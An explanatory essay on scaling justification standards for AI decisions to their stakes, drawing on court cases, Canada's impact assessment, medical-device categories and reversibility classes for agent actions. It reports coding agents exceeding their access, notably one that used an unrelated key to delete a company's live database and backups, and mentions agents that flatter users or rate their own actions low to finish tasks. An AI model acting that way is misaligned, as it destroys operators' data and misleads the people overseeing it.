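# How explanation standards for AI decisions should scale with stakes

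## What an explanation standard is and what counts as stakes

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or recommend decisions that range in importance from sorting email to deciding who keeps a welfare payment. An explanation standard is a rule that sets how deep the justification for such a decision must go, how well evidence must support it, and how easy it must be for someone else to check. Laws and professional codes already contain rules of this kind, though they rarely call them explanation standards. The standard should rise with the stakes because writing a full justification for every automated decision would take more effort than most of them warrant, while requiring no justification would leave people without a defence against serious mistakes. It is harder to settle how steeply the standard should rise, and in which respects.

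Three examples show the range of stakes in AI decisions. An email filter classifies a message as spam and moves it to a folder the recipient seldom opens. A government system reviews the file of a worker on disability benefits and recommends that the agency end the payments. An AI agent, a program that can run commands as well as write text, is about to delete the only copy of a company's database.

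The benefit and database decisions closely resemble real events. A US worker named Eldridge began receiving disability benefits in 1968 and lost them in 1972, after a state agency concluded, without using AI, that he had recovered. His challenge became *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a leading Supreme Court case on the procedure that officials owe. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the opinion. The database decision resembles one made on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a login credential, found a digital key in an unrelated file and used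 it to run the deletion. Fortune (2025) reported a similar accident in which Replit's agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes.

### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how or why a decision came about. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) uses the term for a human-readable description of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a conclusion, and says it should let an observer tell how much a given input mattered. A justification gives reasons and evidence that the decision is right, whether or not they caused it. Miller draws this distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

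After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent what had happened. It wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had not understood the command. If true, this explains the deletion but doesn't justify it. The explanation is also doubtful because, as Live Science notes, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and earlier studies have found agents writing what pleases the user. In the benefit case, an official might accept the system's recommendation out of habit and only later find medical reports that support it. The reports may justify the decision, but they don't explain it, because they played no part in it.

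Legal writers disagree about how distinct explanation and justification are. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), drawing on the scholar Malgieri, treats explanation as part of justification. To justify a decision, the decision-maker identifies the factors that led to the outcome and then adds why the outcome was right and just. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, separates the two, using a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrives at a conclusion) and the context of justification (how they defend it). Górski argues that when technical tools show a rejected loan applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection, they provide something comparable to a record of a judge's firing neurons, which we do not ask judges for. The lender should instead give the applicant the facts of the case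 and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, joined by an argument the applicant can follow and act on.

That argument is persuasive about what an applicant can use, but it is weaker when someone suspects that the real cause was improper. A lender that turned someone down for their age could still assemble respectable reasons afterwards, and only an explanation would expose the real cause. Górski accepts that technical explanations can reveal age discrimination and so supply an argument for court. A standard for serious decisions may therefore have to require both supporting reasons and an explanation, and whoever drafts it should be clear about which one each clause demands.

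### Depth, evidence and verifiability

Depth is how much of the reasoning a justification gives, from the main factor alone to every step and the alternatives rejected. Evidence is the support for its claims. Verifiability is how far someone other than the explainer can check those claims, and how much effort that takes. Increasing one of these does not by itself increase the others.

Idaho's health department used a formula, which was not AI, to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When people first asked how it calculated the amounts, it replied that the method was a trade secret, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that sued. Later the department attached the whole calculation to each notice, with a spreadsheet of weights and an inventory of needs about six pages long. One participant's budget had dropped from $42,887.07 to $34,218.66, and the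 judge studied her spreadsheets but could not work out why (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2012). The notice was detailed, but no one could use it to check the reduction. The court wanted a short statement of what had changed in her circumstances and in the department's rules. The department estimated that the plaintiffs' proposed changes would cost $131,600 a year for two more analysts, and perhaps millions for a new database. A former assessor estimated that listing and explaining the changes in a person's needs would take half an hour at most.

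Strong evidence can also be unavailable to the person affected. Idaho's assessors scored each participant in a copyrighted booklet of about 20 pages, and a few points could change a participant's budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at their answers but could not copy them, and the department kept the booklet out of appeal hearings. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) held that this violated due process, because participants could not prove a scoring error without the scores.

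An explanation can be shallow and weak as evidence but easy to check. An email filter might label a message "you have never written to this sender", which is weak evidence of spam but takes the owner seconds to check. An explanation can also be deep but poorly supported. An agent might write two pages of careful reasoning about why a database is no longer in use without having run a single test. This second combination deserves particular suspicion. A language model can easily write more text, but evidence and checkability are harder to provide, so a rule that only requires "more explanation" will tend to add depth.

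### Stakes and irreversibility

Stakes are how much is lost if a decision is wrong, counting losses from wrongly acting and from wrongly not acting.

| Decision | If acting is wrong | If not acting is wrong | Undoing a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an email | The owner misses a message, perhaps a job offer | The owner sees junk or opens a fraudulent message | Easy, until a deadline in the message passes |
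| End a disability benefit | A disabled worker loses an income | The agency pays someone who no longer qualifies | Back pay returns the money but not the months without it |
| Delete a database | The company loses its records | The company pays for storage, or keeps data it should erase | Impossible if no other copy exists |

The harm from not acting is easy to overlook because it usually falls on no one in particular. The Supreme Court considered it in Eldridge's case, reasoning that if every worker could keep full benefits until after a hearing, most would ask for one, and the government would in practice recover little of what it overpaid. Because the budget is limited, the Court added, that cost "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

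Irreversibility is how hard it is to undo a decision's effects. It is separate from the size of the loss, since a large loss can sometimes be repaired and a small one can be permanent. Eldridge would have received full back pay had he won. But more than a year passed between the end of payments and a decision after a hearing, and the Court accepted that he had at least an arguable claim to harm that later payments could not repair. It still ruled that the agency need not hold an evidentiary hearing before ending benefits, partly because disability benefits do not depend on financial need and a family that fell below subsistence could turn to other aid.

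How reversible an action is also depends on the system around it. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud host Railway. Customers who deleted a storage volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion sent by a program took effect at once. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by programs, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes. The same command is now far less dangerous, so nobody can judge whether it is reversible from the command alone.

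PocketOS was lucky. The host first indicated that it could not recover the data and then restored it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Other owners may not be so lucky. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season and months of work. A lucky recovery should not lower the standard in hindsight, because the standard should depend on what the decision-maker had grounds to believe beforehand. An agent that was guessing had no grounds to count on the host's disaster backups.

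### Who has to prove what

The party with the burden of proof loses if it fails to make its case. Under the law in 1976, workers had a continuing burden of showing, with medical evidence, that they were unable to work, so a file with little evidence counted against them. If the agency had had to prove recovery instead, the same file would have kept the payments going. Whoever configures an agent makes a similar choice between "delete unless someone objects" and "keep unless the agent can show that deletion is safe".

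The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker accepts a claim. In common-law courts, most civil claims need only be more likely true than not, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Decision theorists use a related idea called a confidence threshold. When the probability of being right is above the threshold, acting has a lower expected loss than not acting.

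Several older fields have had to decide how much justification is enough. Courts use graded standards of proof, and administrative law sets out which reasons officials must give and when. In medicine, informed consent requires a doctor to tell the patient about risks and alternatives before treatment, while the patient can still refuse. Safety engineers deal with hazards that may allow no second attempt, and they ask a developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

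### One decision or a whole system

Justifying a single decision means showing that it was right on the facts of that case. Justifying the deployment of a system means showing that its decisions are good enough taken together, that its errors do not fall arbitrarily on some people, and that there is a workable way to correct them. Showing one does not establish the other. Suppose a filter wrongly hides one legitimate email in 10,000. Each mistake is trivial, but a service that handles a billion legitimate emails a day will hide 100,000 of them. The stakes of the deployment are the combined stakes of all its decisions, and an explanation standard applied only to one email at a time does not account for them.

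The Idaho litigation turned from the notices to the formula. Sixteen people sued on behalf of a programme's roughly 3,600 participants, and the key evidence concerned how the department had built and maintained its tool. The department used only 733 of its initial 3,512 records, mostly because the rest were erroneous or incomplete, and its own analyst found one region substantially under-represented. By the department's own estimate, the tool gave inadequate budgets to as many as 15% of participants. The department knew that the formula needed recalculating every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little. It argued that the average participant spent less than the authorised budget. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho replied that "Averages do not negate specifics" and held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people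 of their property.

The court also relied on the fact that when staff still reviewed the tool's results on reconsideration, they raised 62% of the budgets. That probably overstates the tool's error rate, because people with adequate budgets had little reason to seek a review. The choice of base can matter a lot. In Eldridge's case, the parties cited reversal rates from 3.3% overall to 58.6% among appealed reconsideration decisions. The Supreme Court treated such numbers as relevant but not controlling, and held that procedure should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That is a sensible way to design a system, but it doesn't help the person who is the exception, who still needs a justification of the particular decision and a way to contest it.

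The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, makes a similar distinction in its guidance *What goes into an explanation?* Process-based explanations show that an organisation designed and governed its system responsibly, while outcome-based explanations explain the reasoning behind a particular result.

### Who the justification is for

The same guidance names three audiences: people affected by a decision, staff who use the system, and auditors or other outside reviewers. People affected by a decision need to know what it was based on and how to challenge it. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) aims for them to understand enough to make an informed, critical judgement of the outcome as a whole. It aims for staff and other operators to be able to give their own solid justification for what they decide. Auditors need material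 that would only confuse the other two groups, such as logs, test results and error rates across thousands of cases.

Better wording will not always be enough for the person affected. An Idaho service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the budget notice, and none could have prepared an appeal without a lot of help. The court therefore ordered the department to plan for a competent helper for every participant before it confirmed a reduction. In the database case, the car rental firms that lost their bookings would not have seen a justification in time. The operator needs it before the command runs, including what the command will destroy and whether anyone can restore it.

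### Language models, agents and training

A language model learns from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. The trace reads like an explanation, but separate evidence is needed to establish whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. A language model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, so that it can search files, run code or use login keys, and then choose its next step based on the results.

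Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times, giving each attempt a reward according to a scoring rule, and making high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The result depends heavily on which attempts the rule rewards. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention (declining to answer or act for lack of confidence) both score 0. A guess then never scores lower than an abstention, so training will push the model towards answering however low its confidence is.

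## How the stakes of a decision are measured

A rule that demands more justification for higher-stakes decisions needs a way to rate the stakes. Canada's government adds up points from a questionnaire, medical regulators have proposed looking up a category in a small table, and researchers working on AI agents have begun to sort individual actions by whether they can be undone. Each method can underrate a serious decision, but in different ways.

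### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments that fully or partly automate administrative decisions must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about the safeguards in place, worth up to 77. A risk score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III and anything higher at Level IV. The level determines how much outside review and human involvement the system needs, and how much explanation the department owes people.

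A system with 90 of the 169 possible risk points, or 53%, would be at Level III. If the department also scored at least 80% on the mitigation questions, which takes 62 of the 77 points, it would deduct 15% from its risk score. The 90 would become 76.5, or 45%, and the system would drop to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay at Level III. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay cases contains an actual deduction, from 54 points to 46, which did not change the level because both scores fell within Level II.

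Reversibility and duration seem to add little to the score. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives departments four answers to choose from on reversibility, from "reversible" to "irreversible", and four on duration, from brief to perpetual. In assessments that departments completed under an earlier version, "reversible" scored 1 point and "likely reversible" scored 2. If each further step also adds 1 point and the current version keeps this scoring, an irreversible decision scores only 3 points more than a reversible one, less than 2% of the total. In the earlier version, a connection to other IT systems added 4 points.

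The section on impact is worth 52 points, fewer than the 55 for the section on data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and on the type of decision would get 60 points, or 36%. It would stay at Level II unless it got about 26 more points elsewhere, for example for using sensitive personal data or a secret algorithm. Most systems with grave effects probably do get those extra points, but the score measures a project's overall risk, and stakes are only one part of that.

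A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no points, but for the risk questions it gives a lower risk score to a department that knows less. If the department with 90 points could not answer questions that had contributed six of them, its score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the system would drop to Level II although its risks were the same.

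The maximum score used to calculate the percentages has also changed. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions worth 126 points. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe a model that sorted old employment-insurance claims awaiting recalculation, so that staff could close those where the benefit would not change. It scored 27 points and was rated Level II. In another set of Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the same analyst later assessed a similar model for a workload of about 300,000 recalculations a year. That model scored 30 points but was rated Level I, most likely because the maximum had grown in between. Some of the analyst's answers had also changed, including whether the project was in an area of intense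 public scrutiny or frequent litigation. The analyst first answered yes, which added 3 points, and later answered no.

### The medical-device matrix

In a points system, good answers in one area can make up for bad answers in another. A matrix avoids this. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, proposed one for medical software that is not part of a hardware device. In IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the category depends on how serious the patient's situation is and what the software's output is for:

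| What the output is for | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving background information | I | I | II |
| Guiding the next test or treatment | I | II | III |
| Treating or diagnosing directly | II | III | IV |

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) calls a situation critical when accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. A serious situation normally leaves more time, so the user has a chance to notice a wrong recommendation. If lay people will use the software in a serious situation without professional support, IMDRF treats the situation as critical, presumably because they are less likely to notice errors. Software that analyses scans to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in Category IV, the highest. Software that stores old blood-pressure readings for a doctor to review later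 is in Category I, the lowest. A product with several uses is placed in the highest category that applies to any of them.

The matrix is weakest at the boundaries between its rows. IMDRF puts software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is malignant in Category IV, but software that photographs and monitors a lesion to supplement a doctor's other information in Category III. The lower category makes sense if doctors weigh that other information, but if busy doctors simply accept the output, the second product has much the same stakes as the first. Its category would stay the same, because it depends on the manufacturer's statement of what the product is for. A benefits system that only recommends decisions has the same problem when officials approve them out of habit.

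IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the matrix and differs from Canada's practice in two ways. It advises manufacturers to categorise risk before applying any controls, so safeguards do not lower the risk category. It also notes that experts do not agree on how to estimate how often software will fail, and suggests setting the probability of failure at 1 and estimating the risk from other factors. A lack of knowledge therefore raises the estimated risk, whereas in Canada it lowers the score.

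For an explanation standard, IMDRF's approach is safer. Canada's mitigation questions include whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions, so a department can earn points for giving reasons and use them to qualify for a level that requires fewer reasons. A better rule would give credit only for safeguards that reduce the loss an error causes, such as the 48 hours that the cloud host Railway gave its customers to undo a deletion. Consultation and record-keeping may prevent errors or help to trace them, but they don't reduce what a person loses when an error happens.

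### Small decisions that form a pattern

Both methods concentrate on what a decision does to one person. The Canadian questions cover the proportion of clients that a system applies to, but not the number. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) argue in *Algorithmic decision-making* that this focus can mislead, because a decision with low stakes on its own may create a right to an explanation if it belongs to a pattern of decisions whose combined stakes are high. This is their objection to what they call the Simple Stakes Thesis, which holds that an algorithmic decision creates the right if and only if its stakes are high. They conclude that the right is more demanding than people have recognised, and that stakes are much harder to use as a test for it.

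For example, in the first employment-insurance assessment, Employment and Social Development Canada estimated that claimants whose files the model wrongly closed would lose $300 at the median and $900 on average, and rated the economic impact as little to none. If, hypothetically, a model made this mistake in 1% of 300,000 recalculations a year, claimants would together lose $2.7 million a year. Individual losses would also vary widely around the $900 average. Since half of these claimants would lose $300 or less, the other half would have to lose at least $1,500 on average.

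If a spam filter hides 100,000 legitimate emails a day and its errors fall at random, hardly anyone suffers more than a nuisance, and explaining each hidden message in detail would help few people. But the total number of errors gives the service a reason to justify the filter as a whole, using error rates and tests.

Suppose a spam filter's errors cluster on one sender. A small shop sends 2,000 order confirmations in a day, and the filter hides all of them because it treats the shop's address as suspicious. Each customer misses one message, but the shop may lose many of its customers. The email service's overall error rate hardly changes. The shop has a strong claim to an explanation, even though no single hidden email mattered much.

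The argument is strongest when many small decisions fall on the same person or group. It doesn't show that the service owes every recipient a full explanation, but a short reason attached to each decision would still be useful, because people can only discover a pattern by comparing individual cases. If every hidden message carried a line such as "sender's address has a poor reputation", the shop could find the cause by asking a few customers.

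Adding up harm across decisions also needs a limit, because almost every decision belongs to some large group, and if any group counted, almost no decision would have low stakes. A reasonable starting point is to add up the harm from decisions that one system makes against the same person or group for the same reason. This would still miss cases where several email services rely on the same list of suspicious addresses, since each would count only its own share of the harm.

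### Rating an agent's actions

With AI agents, a single rating for the whole system is too coarse, because the same agent may read a file one second and delete a database the next. Several research groups proposed in 2026 to rate each action by how far anyone can undo it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out five classes:

| Class | What undoing the action takes | Example | Default policy |
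|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Reading from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Restoring the exact earlier state | Saving a change in the version-control system Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost, to reach an acceptable state | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
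| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Sending information to outsiders | Never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the party responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. The deletion at PocketOS fails the second condition because the company depended on its host to recover the data. The action was therefore at best hard to recover.

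The classes come from a register that the developers write in advance, in this case with AI assistance. Each tool is classed by its broadest possible effect, and rules can lower the class for narrow uses, such as a simple query that only reads data. A tool missing from the register normally goes into R4, so here too a lack of knowledge raises the rating. Whoever deploys the agent can lower a class by recording a reason, but disclosures to outsiders always stay in R4.

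These classes are easier to define than to apply. The register covers 536 tools, and Sufi rated 148 of them again, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower, partly because of different assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and who might have seen the change. An action can also become harder to undo over time. In tests that simulated a colleague editing a file after a copy was saved, restoring the copy erased the colleague's work every time.

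*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four similar classes but treats a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would put the same email in R4 if it went to an outsider. Each view fits some emails, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the release of a medical record. A class assigned only by tool will therefore be wrong for some of that tool's uses.

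Zhai and colleagues also describe how an early step constrains later ones. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip and then changes the destination. The agent can freely discard its notes and can cancel a ticket for a fee. But if it has already made an unrecoverable payment, no later plan can fully satisfy the new request, however capable the model is. The proof follows directly from the definitions of the classes, so it organises the problem but adds no new evidence. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes the related point that the harm from a wrong action includes all its later effects.

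An action that looks harmless by itself can be risky in combination with others. An agent that deletes an old backup may do no immediate harm, but if it then makes a mistake in the live database, the company can no longer use that backup to repair the error. The rating of the deletion should therefore include the options it removes. Steps can also combine to disclose private data. Once an agent has read such data, an ordinary web request could carry it to an outsider, so Waghmare and Sufi's software raises these requests to R4 unless the destination is on an approved list.

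*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each step in a plan from 0 to 1 for how well the agent could reverse it, and gives the whole plan the score of its weakest step. Adding up points would hide a single dangerous step in a long plan. A plan with steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0 scores 0, whereas an average would give it 0.62. The software blocks anything below 0.8. In simulated customer service, it raised the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but one of the stronger models fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks.

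Those scores measure how well the agents completed their tasks, so they don't measure how much harm the software prevented. They do suggest that reversibility alone is not enough to rate stakes. An action that is hard to undo may be what the customer needs, and blocking it would hurt the customer. An irreversible action can also be trivial, such as deleting a temporary file nobody needs. A full stakes rating has to combine reversibility with the size of the loss, including the loss from not acting.

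### Who should set the rating

The party that would have to do more work after a high rating often supplies the rating or the facts behind it. Canadian departments, for example, assess their own systems. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reported that the departments do not have to work with the Treasury Board team that oversees the process, and that a director on the team acknowledged differences in quality.

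The published assessments contain some weak answers. In its second employment-insurance assessment, Employment and Social Development Canada rated the effects as brief and reversible, and the impact on rights and on equality as little to none. It justified all of these ratings with the same paragraph about easing officers' workload. Mistakes can also raise a score. Public Services and Procurement Canada reported a moderate impact on health and well-being because its assistant would spare staff dull tasks, and this benefit increased its risk score.

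Departments must publish their results, which lets outsiders find such answers. But the requirements for formal review depend on the system's level. The first employment-insurance model, at Level II, needed either a review by at least one outside expert or a peer-reviewed publication, while the second, at Level I, needed neither. A department that rates its system too low can therefore avoid the review that might have corrected the rating.

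Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that policy should define which agent actions count as high impact and tie that definition to specific tools, so that the model does not have to infer impact from the wording of a request. They point out that common tests of agents give credit for finished tasks and little or none for a justified pause. If an agent rated the impact of its own actions, training on such scores would favour low ratings, because a low rating lets the agent finish. Kang and colleagues exclude ratings drafted by a language model until a person has approved them.

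Companies that make tools also have an interest in understating risk, since customers may prefer tools that interrupt them less often. Waghmare and Sufi compared their register with the tool makers' own labels for 481 tools. For 20 tools, the maker's label would have let an agent act where the register required approval. The maker's label was stricter for 41 tools, so the comparison doesn't suggest that makers generally understate the risk. But the register is only a draft and can't show which label was right.

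An outsider rating a system's stakes alone may not know what data the system uses or what backups exist. It makes more sense for the operator to supply the facts and for someone who gains nothing from a low rating to apply the scale. Whoever wants the lower rating should bear the burden of proof, so a question counts as high risk until the operator answers it.

How ratings can be checked depends on how many there are. Canadian agencies had published only 22 assessments by August 2024, few enough for an independent reviewer to check every one. AI agents can take far too many actions for that, so people need to set the classes for each tool in advance and check a sample of actions afterwards. People affected by a system should also be able to challenge its rating. The shop whose order confirmations disappeared, for example, knows about a loss that a reviewer would not find in the filter's average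 error rate.

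## How the costs of error set the confidence required

A stakes rating measures how much a decision matters, but not how sure an operator should be before acting. Decision theory sets a confidence threshold by comparing the harm of wrongly acting with the harm of wrongly not acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces this method's use in standards of proof to papers that Kaplan and Cullison published in 1968 and 1969. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about the method ever since, and most of their objections apply equally to a threshold in software.

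### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an agency must decide whether to end a worker's disability benefit. Let p be the probability that the worker has recovered, so that ending the benefit would be right. If the agency ends it, there is a 1 − p chance that a disabled person wrongly loses an income, and the expected loss is (1 − p) × C(wrong action). If the agency keeps paying, there is a chance p that it pays someone who no longer qualifies, and the expected loss is p × C(wrong inaction). Ending the benefit has the lower expected loss when

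(1 − p) × C(wrong action) < p × C(wrong inaction)

which rearranges to

p > C(wrong action) / [C(wrong action) + C(wrong inaction)]

If a wrongful termination causes a loss of 10 and a wrongful continuation causes a loss of 2, the confidence threshold for ending the benefit is 10/12, or about 0.83. An agency that is 80% sure termination is correct should keep paying, because ending the benefit has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and continuing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. At 90%, the expected losses are 1 and 1.8, so the agency should end the benefit.

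Each cost in the formula is the difference in value between the wrong outcome and the right one in the same situation. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) shows how overlooking this produces the wrong threshold. Lillquist, a legal scholar whom Jellema cites, gave a correct acquittal a value of 0, a correct conviction 1, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. Convicting an innocent person instead of acquitting them therefore loses 10, and acquitting a guilty person instead of convicting them loses 2, which gives a threshold of 0.83. Comparing only the values of the two errors, 10 and 1, would wrongly give 0.91.

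Small disagreements about how to value correct outcomes can move the threshold a long way. Jellema reports proposals that all treat a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal but produce thresholds ranging from 55% to 95%. An agency that announces a threshold should therefore publish the costs it used to set it, because people can't dispute the reasoning from the number alone.

The threshold can also be far below one half. If a missed cancer does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary second test, a clinic should order the test whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. "The patient probably does not have cancer" would not justify skipping the test, because it would be true of almost everyone the clinic ought to test.

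### Large costs and lopsided costs

Multiplying both costs by 100 leaves the threshold where it was, because the factor of 100 cancels out. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, uses this point against the common claim that criminal trials need strong proof because so much is at stake. A grave charge makes a wrongful conviction worse, but it makes a wrongful acquittal worse too. The threshold rises only when the cost of wrongly acting grows faster than the cost of wrongly not acting. The costs below are invented to show the pattern:

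| Decision | Cost of wrongly acting | Cost of wrongly not acting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an email | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| End a disability benefit | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| End the benefit, with both costs 100 times larger | 1,000 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Delete a database that seems unused | 10,000 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Order a second cancer test | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |

On these figures, a spam filter and a benefits agency need the same confidence. Few people would say they owe the same justification, so a confidence threshold can only be one part of an explanation standard. Larger stakes also raise what decision theorists call the value of information, which here means the value of checking further before deciding. At 80% confidence, wrongly choosing to end the benefit adds 0.4 to the expected loss, but with losses 100 times larger it adds 40, so checking that might prevent the mistake is worth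 100 times as much.

Irreversibility affects the threshold when it adds to only one of the two costs. Deleting the database in the table requires near certainty because nobody can restore it. If the host kept deleted data for 48 hours, as Railway now does, the cost of a wrong deletion might fall from 10,000 to 10, lowering the threshold to 0.91.

The evidence needed to reach a threshold of 0.83 also depends on how likely recovery was beforehand. Suppose a medical report is ten times as likely for a worker who has recovered as for one who has not. In a group where half the workers have recovered, the report raises the probability of recovery to 91%, which is enough to end the benefit. In a group where only one in ten has recovered, the same report raises it to 53%, well below the threshold. An official who treats the report as sufficient for everyone will wrongly end many benefits in the second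 group.

### The three legal standards

American courts use three main standards of proof. Judges rarely attach numbers to them, so the probabilities here are rough figures that Kaplow and Jellema report from the legal literature. The last column shows the error costs that would justify each probability.

| Standard | Typical use | Rough probability | Cost of wrongly acting, if wrongly not acting costs 1 |
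|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Private disputes over money | Above 50% | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Commitment to a mental hospital, deportation | About 75% | 3 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90% to 99% | 9 to 99 |

The choice between two standards of proof decided the outcome of *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The boy's lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove this beyond reasonable doubt. The judge agreed but said that state law required only a preponderance of the evidence, and sent the boy to a training school where he could have stayed for six years. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases, and that a child who faces confinement for a criminal act is entitled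 to the same protection.

Justice Harlan, who agreed with the result, explained the standards in terms of the costs of error. In a lawsuit over money, wrongly favouring one party is generally no worse than wrongly favouring the other, so the court should believe whichever account is more probable. In a criminal case, Harlan wrote, society considers it far worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go free. The majority added that criminal law loses its moral force if people doubt whether the convicted are guilty, a harm that is harder to express as a cost in any single case.

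The U.S. Supreme Court chose the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). A mother had asked a Texas court to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. The son accepted that he was ill but disputed that he was dangerous, and argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court had held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough.

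Much of its reasoning fits the formula. A preponderance standard would divide the risk of error equally between the person and the state, although the person stood to lose much more. But the harms from the two kinds of error were closer in size than in a criminal trial. Doctors and relatives would keep observing the patient and could get a mistaken commitment corrected, and a seriously ill person who went without treatment would also suffer.

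The Court also argued that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt. The formula does not support lowering the standard for this reason. If it requires 95% confidence and the evidence can only ever provide 80%, not acting has the lower expected loss. A lower standard is justified only if inaction would itself be very harmful, and in that case the reason is the harm rather than the difficulty of proof. Likewise, a developer should not be granted a lower standard merely because its model cannot reach the confidence a task requires.

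Under a vague standard of proof, two defendants with the same evidence against them can get different verdicts. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) describes how appeals courts discourage judges from defining reasonable doubt, while studies of mock juries and surveys of judges find that people understand the phrase in very different ways. A computer system can at least apply the same numerical threshold to every case, provided the probabilities it compares with that threshold are sound.

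### Why a threshold does not fix the ratio of errors

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or 0.91. Voltaire's ratio of two to one gives 0.67, Matthew Hale's five to one gives 0.83, John Fortescue's twenty to one gives 0.95, and Benjamin Franklin's hundred to one gives 0.99.

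DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that a court using a threshold of 0.91 will not necessarily wrongly acquit ten people for each one it wrongly convicts. The threshold can produce any ratio of errors, including more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them apart from the innocent. Pi and colleagues quote a federal judge who mistakenly inferred the ratio from the threshold in 1978, equating a 95% standard with twenty guilty people going free for each innocent person convicted.

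Suppose a court tries 110 people. For 100 of them the probability of guilt is 0.92, so the court convicts them all, and about eight of them are innocent. For the other ten the probability is 0.5, so the court acquits them, and about five of them are guilty. The court has followed its threshold, but wrongful convictions outnumber wrongful acquittals eight to five. If it had also tried another 150 people with a probability of 0.5, it would have made about 80 wrongful acquittals and eight wrongful convictions, a ratio of ten to one, without treating any of the original 110 differently.

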